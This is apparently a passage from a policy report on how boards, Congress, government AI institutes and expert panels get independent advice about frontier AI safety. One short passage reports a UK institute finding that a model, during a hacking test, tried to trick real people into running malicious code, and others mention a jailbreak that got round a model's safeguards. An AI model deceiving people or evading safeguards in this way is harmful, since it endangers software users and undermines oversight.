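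Other critics worried about how the board seat would affect Christiano. On the online forum LessWrong, people replying to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* argued that AI companies had already captured much of the safety field, and that a director could not speak frankly about the company. One of them resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research centre where Christiano's views are influential. Another asked about OpenAI's former exit agreement, which restricted departing staff from criticising the company. Christiano confirmed that he had signed it and had never said so publicly. The commenters saw this as a reason to doubt that he would speak out if the committee failed, though one of them found his explanation reasonable.

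Christiano's November interview is some evidence against the fear that he would go silent. It is weaker evidence that he would vote on the committee to stop a release his colleagues want, because criticising an industry in public is easier. He wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI, and every other developer, by behaviour and results they can verify, and he does not ask them to take his presence as reassurance.

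### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's main outside check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which dates from 2023. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect some of the company's directors, and over time a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. But a large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

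Anthropic's trustees have less say over any one model than OpenAI's committee does. Anthropic's executives decide on releases, so a trustee who thought a model unsafe could not veto its release, but could help replace the directors who tolerated it. Replacing directors is a slow way to respond to an imminent release, but it affects more than one model because whoever picks the directors also influences whose advice they take. The trustees seem to depend largely on the company for technical advice, although METR's reviews of its risk reports give them a second opinion.

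The two companies' directors also have different legal duties. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires such a company's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's for-profit arm is also a public benefit corporation, but the attorneys general barred its directors from considering shareholders' interests in decisions about safety.

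Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 brought its board under rules that do not apply to private companies. A listed company must have an audit committee that can hire its own advisors and that, within a year of listing, consists entirely of independent directors. The directors now also answer to many more investors, who can sue over misleading statements about safety and will notice how a delayed release affects the share price. The listing rules do not require a safety committee or give the trustees any technical staff. OpenAI may soon face the same change, as it reportedly plans to list in 2027 or earlier. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

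Less is known about Google and Meta. Neither is known to have a board committee that can stop a model's release. In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described two internal councils that review safety, both under its own executives. In 2024 Meta recruited four outside technology executives and investors to advise its management on AI and other products, but they had no authority over releases. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and at Google's parent, Alphabet, so a director who acted on advice the founders disliked could lose their seat at the next election.

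### What the law asks of directors

Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the corporation law protects directors who rely on others. Directors who act in good faith may rely on the company's records and on information from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on an outside expert if the expert was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence. The section also applies to nonprofit corporations unless their charters provide otherwise.

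Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert they chose with care, which is close to Goldman's advice to judge the expert instead of the claim. The courts have limited this defence. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, based mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court held them liable because the law does not protect "blind" reliance. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court listed ways shareholders could defeat the defence, such as showing that the directors had not in fact relied on the expert, had chosen the expert carelessly, or had ignored a problem so obvious that no advice could excuse them.

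A director who asks sensible questions about a safety briefing and believes the answers is therefore fairly safe from a lawsuit. The statute does not require advisors to be independent, and it covers the company's own employees regardless of how they were chosen. A director who relies on five engineers who have all read the same flawed evaluation would be as well protected as one who relies on five separate testers. OpenAI's committee may have to do slightly more, because it belongs to the nonprofit while the people who brief it work for the for-profit company. A court might treat those people as outside experts, whom the nonprofit must choose with care, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

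Directors must also make some effort to find out about their company's central risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for discussing food safety, and managers did not pass on the warnings they received. By analogy, an AI company's board would be unwise to have no system for hearing about dangerous models. But the duty is to set up a reporting system in good faith, and a system that relies entirely on managers' reports could satisfy it.

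Federal rules go further for two subjects, accounting and executive pay. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, lets the audit committee of a listed company hire independent lawyers and other advisors whenever it thinks them necessary. The company must pay them what the committee decides is appropriate, so managers cannot block advice by refusing funding.

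Committees that set executives' pay have a similar right under rules that followed the financial crisis of 2008. Before choosing an advisor, such a committee must consider six factors that bear on the advisor's independence. They translate easily to safety:

| What a pay committee must consider | The same question about a safety advisor |
|---|---|
| Other services the advisor's firm provides to the company | Does the evaluator also sell the developer training data or security work? |
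| The company's fees as a share of the firm's revenue | How much of the evaluator's income comes from this developer? |
| The firm's policies for preventing conflicts of interest | May its staff own AI shares or move straight to a job at the developer? |
| Business or personal ties to members of the committee | Has the advisor worked with one of the directors? |
| Shares in the company that the advisor owns | Does the advisor still hold shares from an earlier job there? |
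| Business or personal ties to the company's executives | Is the advisor a friend or former colleague of the chief executive? |

The committee must consider these six factors, but it may still choose an advisor who does badly on all of them.

No comparable federal rule covers a committee that oversees the safety of AI models. A listed company's audit committee could commission a technical review if it thought a dangerous model threatened the accounts. But its job is to protect investors, and much of the harm from a model could fall on people who own no shares. The conditions on OpenAI are the nearest equivalent, but they include neither a right to hire outside advisors at the company's expense nor a test of those advisors' independence.

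A board could adopt both by amending the committee's charter, without waiting for a legislature. It would also have to decide what access to give the advisor. An accountant can work from ledgers that every company must keep, while someone checking a safety claim may need an unreleased model, its training records and permission to question staff. OpenAI's nonprofit is in a better position than most because it has its own money to pay such a person and a contractual claim on the company's models and research.

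## Where do legislatures get technical advice on AI?

A legislature needs advice on hundreds of bills, whereas a board needs it about one company. Legislators may also distrust any expert whom the other party likes. In the 1960s the US Congress had few experts of its own. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees took advice from the same scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised it until 1995.

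### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

The chair of any congressional committee could request a study from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), as could the office's governing board, or its director after consulting the board. Ordinary members could not, and a committee's senior minority member had to go through the chair. The board consisted of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. It decided which studies went ahead, appointed the director, and could subpoena witnesses and documents, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a history by the Congressional Research Service.

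For each study, staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) brought together outside experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another, and contractors did much of the research. The reports set out options and their likely effects but did not recommend one, leaving the value judgements to elected members.

The US Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 publications in 23 years, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Transformer reports that the office cost about $22 million a year by the end, or $45 million in today's money. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143.

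The office had a balanced board but was not trusted at first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) recounts that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members also had their own aides working inside it. The board then stopped choosing staff and panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of party fights.

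In 1984 the Pentagon asked the OTA to withdraw a paper that cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Experts from the missile programme and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned the paper's accuracy. Gibbons consulted three other analysts, who told him to stand by it, and he did. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, generally praised the office's independence but called these three analysts unsympathetic to missile defence and accused the OTA of trying to discredit the plan. A senator without a physics degree was in the position of Goldman's novice, faced with two sets of experts who both seemed biased. Gibbons's refusal to withdraw the paper showed that the OTA could resist the executive, but some Republicans took it as proof of bias.

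### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they started with Congress itself. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, argued that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated the work of other agencies, though he admitted it "has done a good job". Other critics thought its reports leaned liberal. Many, including some supporters, found it too slow, because a full report took 18 months to two years and could arrive after the vote.

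Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the other agencies employed auditors and budget analysts and also faced cuts. Henry Hyde, a Republican, backed a plan to move most of the OTA's analysts to the Congressional Research Service and cut the cost by about a third, but Congress did not adopt it.

The claim of duplication looks weak in hindsight. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and was one of the agencies Packard had in mind, published only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020. The complaint about speed was fairer, since an AI company may release several generations of models in 18 months.

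The Federation of American Scientists, which wants the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) back, says the office closed because too few members of Congress used it. The rule on who could request studies helps explain why. Democrats controlled the House until January 1995, the OTA's last year, so for nearly all of its existence every House committee chair who could order a study was a Democrat. The politically balanced board gave a few Republicans a say in how the office worked, but most Republicans had never been its clients and had little to lose when it closed.

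### What Congress uses instead

GAO now does most of this work. Its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team started in 2019 with 49 staff and has grown to more than 100, but only some of them work on AI because the team also studies subjects such as hydrogen energy and water sensors. GAO published a two-page explainer on generative AI in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared, and longer assessments in 2024 and 2025. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the OTA.

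GAO serves both parties. Its acting head testified in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) that it regularly works for the chairs or senior minority members of over 90% of standing committees. In the 2025 fiscal year it also answered more than 640 requests for technical help, though about a third of them concerned budget law. GAO is vulnerable to budget cuts. In April 2026 a congressional subcommittee approved a $200 million cut, which the watchdog group POGO wrote would eliminate 1,000 jobs in its letter *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* (2026). No statute protects GAO's technology team from such cuts.

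Members' own staff answer faster but rarely specialise. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is…*, reported in October that no House member appeared to employ anyone directly to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first. Senate staff cannot try much of the technology they are helping to regulate, because their offices are allowed to use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced AI tools, as McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*.

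Committees also hold hearings, where the majority party picks most of the witnesses and each member has a few minutes to question them. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a new agency to license powerful models. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman was qualified to run it. Altman said he loved his current job, and offered to send recommendations when Kennedy asked who else could run the agency.

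Companies also brief members in private, and they spend heavily on lobbying to be heard. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with Meta's $26 million and Google's $16.5 million, according to Transformer. The two AI companies nearly matched their 2025 total in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company. Not all of this lobbying concerns AI, and the totals exclude election spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million given to political groups by AI developers, executives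 and investors before the midterms.

Lobbyists sometimes bring legislators a fully drafted bill. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) describes a draft from AI companies' lobbyists that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Setting those thresholds means deciding how much harm the public should tolerate, even though they look technical. A member also needs technical advice to see how hard it would be to prove before release that a risk is "imminent".

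### Fellows whom outsiders pay

Some congressional offices get an expert free of charge. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship places emerging-technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Private donors cover much of the cost, and critics worry that fellows bring their funders' views.

In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor co-founded Facebook, was funding Horizon fellows in offices that worked on AI rules. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased algorithms, and that the licensing rules they favoured would protect the leading companies. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and did not select fellows for their views on AI risk. Later that year Politico found that Google, Microsoft and other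 companies had helped pay for a separate group of AI fellows that a scientific association had placed in the Senate.

Horizon's reply addresses the charge that funders give fellows orders, but it does not rule out that a programme's reputation affects who applies. People who already worry about AI are more likely to apply to a programme known for that concern, just as people who hope to work in the industry may prefer one that the industry supports. A member can find out who pays a fellow more easily than whether the fellow is right. An office that hosts fellows from programmes with different funders will at least hear different assumptions.

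Kosar thinks private fellowships do more good than harm, especially when they persuade skilled people to stay in government. He also asks why Congress relies on outside money for expertise when it could hire the same people itself.

### Parliaments that kept an office

Germany's parliament has had a technology assessment office since 1990. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a public university and research centre, runs it under contract, and members from each party group on the research committee steer its work. The office published a study of ChatGPT and similar models within six months of ChatGPT's launch. Transformer counts it among the first parliamentary studies of generative AI anywhere.

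Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology dates from 1989, and its board includes members of both houses and outside scientists. It specialises in short briefings that summarise published research. Doctoral students on three-month placements draft many of these briefings. The office published an explainer on AI in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and a short briefing on the policy questions a month later.

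Both offices have lasted for more than 35 years, so a legislature can keep such a service going through changes of government. But their job is easier than the OTA's was, because civil servants draft most laws in a parliamentary system, while Congress has to write its own. The two studies also explained a technology already on sale, which helps members follow a debate but not judge whether a company's claims about an unreleased model are true.

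The table rates each source of advice by how quickly it provides advice, how independent it is of the companies, how much technical expertise it offers and whether members of all parties use it.

| Source of advice | Speed | Independence | Technical depth | Use by all parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The OTA, until 1995 | Poor: up to two years for a full report | Good, though some Republicans alleged bias | Good: staff, contractors and expert panels | Weak: mostly committee chairs |
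| GAO's technology team | Mixed: short notes in months, assessments in years | Good | Fair: about 100 people for all of technology | Good |
| Members' and committees' staff | Very good | Good, but loyal to one side | Usually poor on AI | Poor: each party has its own |
| Hearings | Good | Mixed: many witnesses have a stake | Poor: a few minutes per question | Good, though the majority picks most witnesses |
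| Company briefings | Very good | None | Very good | Good |
| Privately funded fellows | Very good once in place | Depends on funders and selection | Good, but most leave after a year or two | Good |
| German and British offices | Fair: six months to a year on generative AI | Good | Fair: mostly published research | Good |

Companies are the only source that can give quick advice based on deep knowledge of the newest models, but they are also the least independent. A legislator who must rely on their briefings needs someone else, whom Kosar calls a "broker", to point out what the company left out. A fellow or a GAO analyst could do this within days, because finding the gaps in a briefing takes less time than writing a new study.

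### The proposals of 2026

Two of the year's proposals came from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it. The first, in the commission's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would write GAO's technology team into law for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year, about half of what Meta spent on lobbying in 2025. The team would have to recruit specialists in AI and other fields, and tell members at the start of each Congress which subjects it could analyse for them. The second duty addresses the lack of demand that contributed to the OTA's closure.

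The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a science and technology advisor to Congress, with a small office to answer questions from any member. Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, this office would not depend on committee chairs. It would also keep a database of congressional fellows, though the draft does not require it to record who pays them. It would hold monthly briefings with contributions from "leaders in technology industries", which could give companies another platform unless the advisor also invites their critics.

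The advisor would have less protection from party politics than the OTA's director had. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who usually belong to their chamber's majority party, would appoint the advisor. Either chamber could remove the advisor by its own vote, so an advisor who angered the majority in one chamber, as the OTA angered supporters of missile defence, might soon lose the job.

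The third proposal would bring back the OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced it on 29 October. Sean Casten, one of the Democrats, supports the proposal because he trusts himself to judge energy technologies but not cybersecurity (Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the office would have to answer questions within two weeks, and its staff could include scientists on leave from universities or industry for up to a year.

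The two-week limit addresses the old complaint about speed, but it leaves no time to assemble a panel of people who disagree, which is how the OTA earned trust. An engineer on leave from an AI company would have current knowledge but also a reason to stay on good terms with the employer. The bill specifies no budget. The latest request for a revived office was $6 million, while Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a modern equivalent would cost nearly $100 million.

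Congress had passed none of the three by early December. The two commission drafts still needed sponsors when the commission published them in July, and the revival bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won both chambers in November, which should help a bill with mostly Democratic sponsors, but earlier versions failed under both Democratic and Republican majorities. *What the midterm results mean for federal tech policy* (Dille, Robles and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the new majority will investigate many technology issues, which could give members more reason to want their own advisors.

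The advisor in the Tech CONNECT draft could demand information from federal agencies, perhaps including the government's own tests of AI models, but still could not demand it from AI companies. The OTA's board had more power because it could subpoena documents. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that granted this power, so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing a new board. The law forbids the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so it could read a company's safety tests but might need someone else to repeat them.

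## Can government AI institutes keep independent experts?

The British and American government AI institutes employ people who can repeat a company's safety tests or design their own. A minister then gets a result from someone outside the company, and can ask that person what a company briefing left out.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic let both institutes attack several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and it says their findings helped it strengthen the filters. In August 2026 the UK institute published a more alarming result, which Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* summarises. During a hacking test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 tried to trick real people into approving and running malicious code in real open-source software. The institute urged caution in interpreting the incident but said it had not expected such severe behaviour.

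### Money, pay and legal footing

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Top pay for technical staff | About £145,000 in 2025 job adverts | Just under $200,000 on most federal pay scales |
| Senior staff from AI companies | Early leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI |
| Legal footing | Part of the science ministry | Part of the Commerce Department |
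| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary, though the government has other ways to apply pressure |
| Publication of test results | Continuing in August 2026 | Stopped in June 2026 |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts the US centre's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British one. If every employee earned $200,000, that would pay 50 people and leave nothing for computers.

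At recent exchange rates, the two pay ceilings are much closer than the budgets, and both are far below what an experienced researcher can earn at a leading AI company. Some researchers accept the pay cut. Geoffrey Irving, an early research leader at the UK institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. People like them know how developers train and test models, but they may also have friends at the companies they left or own shares in them.

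Neither body was created by statute, so governments can change them quickly. In February 2025 British ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in their institute's name and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The US centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has since been renamed twice.

### The US centre in 2026

In April 2026 the US centre's new director lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been acting director since.

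The White House was already becoming involved. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, says that in about April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

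On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The order divided the testing among several bodies, including the National Security Agency, rather than putting the centre in charge, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains. Days later, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. In August members of Congress began asking why publication had stopped, and it had not resumed by early November.

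By mid-October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI. That month the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff.

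ABC News reports that critics fear the White House will alter or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes, while others think working close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. These views can both be right because the centre has more than one audience. A president who hears directly from the testers may be better advised than one who waits for a memo from the Commerce Department, but Congress, the states and foreign governments have lost the published reports they relied on.

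There is little sign that the centre had gained influence by early November. It had no permanent director and no bigger budget, and its part in the year's most dramatic decision about an AI model is hard to establish.

### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only selected organisations could use it to look for weaknesses in their own software. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either version, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days.

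The technical advice came at least partly from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is not publicly known whether those companies had tested Fable themselves or were only passing on what Amazon had found, in which case their calls would have added almost nothing to the evidence.

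Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which makes a malicious report less likely, but by August it had also completed a $50 billion investment in Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

Some officials wanted controls before they had heard of the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for them before Fable's release. Anthropic had given Mythos to more organisations than the government had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

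No public evidence shows that the US centre, or any other government testers, checked Amazon's report before the order went out. Officials told Politico that they regarded Amazon's findings as "proof" enough, according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That suggests they did not wait for a second test, though it does not rule one out. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence".

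A government tester could have given Amazon's requests to older models to see whether they could do the same things, in which case blocking Fable would protect nobody. Anthropic later ran this comparison and described it in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In Amazon's tests, Fable had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight of the other models it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

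Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. But Anthropic had shown her the report.

The government had some case for acting even if the jailbreak was not severe. Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, as the Center for AI Safety points out, so evidence that people could get round them was a reason to worry. Officials said they had spent hours asking the company to act. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, claimed Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A minister who fears a very large harm may reasonably stop a release first and test afterwards. That argument justifies a short pause while testers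 examine the evidence, and a day or two might have been enough for the comparison with older models.

The US centre tested Fable's safeguards at some point before the controls ended. Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers had tried both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A few weeks earlier, officials had told the centre to stop publishing, so the only public account of its findings comes from Anthropic, whose safeguards it was testing.

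### Access by permission

An institute that wants to test an unreleased AI model has to get it from the developer, whereas government engineers who crash-test cars can buy them from a dealer. Developers have provided models to Britain's institute voluntarily since it opened in 2023.

In September 2026 Anthropic did not submit a new model, Mythos 5.1, to the UK institute. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) notes that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, while similar American organisations had received access. British officials feared that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

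Two weeks after Anthropic decided to hold back Mythos 5.1, Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British until American officials had tested them. At first, the decision had looked like a company avoiding a test. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says the request came from the office of Cairncross, who by then was also helping to manage the US centre. An official described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Yet the UK institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June. It is unclear how far Anthropic was following the government's request when it held back Mythos 5.1, and the company declined to comment.

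On 12 October the British government announced that its institute would again test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the change. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The institute's testers, the best-funded in any government, had lost access to a leading model for reasons unrelated to their competence and needed a politician's help to regain it.

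American testing is voluntary too, but developers have more reason to cooperate. One person told Axios that the June order had created a licensing system in practice, because companies "will not screw with the White House". The order's legal basis is doubtful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it rested on powers never designed for publicly available AI systems. To end the export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

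Access can also come too late to be useful. The White House's unpublished testing framework reportedly encourages companies to submit a model as close to its public release as possible. According to Transformer, employees are not allowed to use a version once it has been submitted, which gives a company a reason to delay submission and keep using earlier, less safe versions internally. Early reports said the framework exempted models whose weights anyone can download, although the administration was considering including them.

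### Independence from companies and from politicians

An advisor is independent of companies, or of politicians, if they cannot reward or punish it for its findings. Government institutes protect their staff fairly well from companies, at least while they work there, because the state pays their salaries. But the state also appoints the director, sets the budget and decides whether the institute may publish, which leaves staff exposed to political pressure. In 2026, the US centre lost two directors and its published reports without any company having to intervene.

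A government can make its testers less dependent on companies by giving them the power to demand models, but if ministers hold that power, the testers become more dependent on ministers. In June American officials showed they could get a model withdrawn within hours. A tester in the White House might be able to get any model on request, but would work for people who had already made up their minds about some of the companies. Herrera and Nolan describe a long feud between the administration and Anthropic, including a dispute over military uses of its models. A finding that Fable was safe would have been unwelcome in that office on 12 June. In another month, officials might not welcome a finding that a favoured company's model was dangerous.

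An institute that protected itself from politicians by not asking ministers for money or legal powers would have to rely on what companies offered. After the June order, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access, a "significant compute allocation" and technical staff to work beside them. A centre with $10 million a year can hardly refuse free computing power. But a company that lends computers and staff can also withdraw them, and its staff may influence which tests the government runs. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, which would reduce this dependence if Congress agreed.

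Companies can also influence an institute through the politicians who control it. The British government has signed partnership agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and hopes they will invest in the country. A minister who has just persuaded the White House to restore access might not want the institute's next report to embarrass Anthropic. There is no evidence that this has happened. The institute's August report on Mythos 5 suggests it was willing to publish awkward findings, but that was before it lost access to a model.

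A statute could protect an institute from both companies and ministers by giving it a right to examine models before release, a budget fixed for several years, a director whom ministers could dismiss only for misconduct, and a duty to publish its findings. Testers would still have to withhold details that could help an attacker, and companies would dispute what counts as a trade secret. Someone outside the ministry, such as a court or a legislative committee, would need to settle those disagreements, because ministers could otherwise use secrecy to suppress a finding.

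Publication may be the hardest of these protections for a government to undo. President Trump dismissed the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 despite her four-year term, but the bureau had already published weak employment figures hours earlier.

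## How are outside expert panels chosen and kept independent?

Members of an outside expert panel earn most of their income elsewhere, so a minister who dislikes their advice cannot cut off their salaries. But whoever pays those salaries may have a stake in the advice.

Three such panels now advise governments on frontier AI. The European Union's Scientific Panel helps the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology advises the US president. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports to the member states of the United Nations. The panels differ most in whether their members can have ties to AI companies. A Google employee could not join the EU panel, but one sits on the UN panel, and a co-founder of Google sits on the president's council.

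| | EU Scientific Panel | US President's council | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the members | The European Commission, after an open call | The president | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who may not join | Employees and contractors of AI providers | Nobody on account of company ties | UN employees, but not company employees |
| What members declare | All relevant interests, in public | Finances, normally in confidence | All relevant interests, to the UN |
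| Who sets the agenda | The AI Office, though members can start work themselves | The president and the co-chairs | The panel, within its mandate |
| Who must answer | The AI Office must decide on an alert within two weeks | The president must report to Congress within a year | Nobody |

### Who may join the EU panel

The European Commission took applications in the summer of 2025 and appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows no more than 60. At least four-fifths must come from EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of these countries should have at least one member, if it has a suitable applicant, and none may have more than three. These quotas help smaller countries trust the panel, but they also prevent the Commission from simply choosing the 60 applicants who know frontier models best. Most members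 work at universities, according to the Commission. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, as chair.

During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could compromise their judgement or could reasonably seem to, including their close relatives' interests, and update the declaration when something changes. The Commission publishes the declarations alongside the members' biographies, and the AI Office can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules.

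The ban covers only current ties to the providers themselves. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, both former OpenAI employees, are members. The regulation does not forbid members from owning shares in an AI company, but they would have to declare them, and the Commission could decide that the shares compromise their independence. A member can also be a professor in a department that takes money from an AI company. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned the Commission about this in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), arguing that AI companies invest in universities partly to influence regulators indirectly.

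People from outside evaluators are harder to classify. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. All three organisations test AI models, which often requires the developer's cooperation. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon (The Irish Times, 2026). An evaluator's employee usually has no personal contract with the developer, so the rule appears to let that person join even if the employer has one. Such a member might hesitate to anger a company that can withdraw access, and might also gain if the AI Office decided that every developer needs outside testing.

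Leaving evaluators out would probably be worse. The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* argued that the panel needed people who, working outside the leading companies, had uncovered models' abilities and risks. It also said earlier European expert groups had too many generalists who were far from the technology. Without evaluators, most members would know unreleased models only from what developers choose to publish.

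Recusal could deal with many of these conflicts. METR is due to examine OpenAI's models from inside the company, so a METR employee on the panel should arguably not vote on an alert about OpenAI. The regulation requires the panel's secretariat to identify and manage conflicts of interest, and requires the Commission to consider them when it assigns tasks. It leaves the details of voting to the panel's own rules of procedure.

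The ban also does not cover campaign groups. Mantas Mazeika, another member, works for the Center for AI Safety, according to CAIS's *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). The centre does research, and its sister organisation lobbies for AI regulation. A company accused in an alert would probably raise this connection, and the objection would have some merit, though less than if the member worked for a rival.

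### How a qualified alert works

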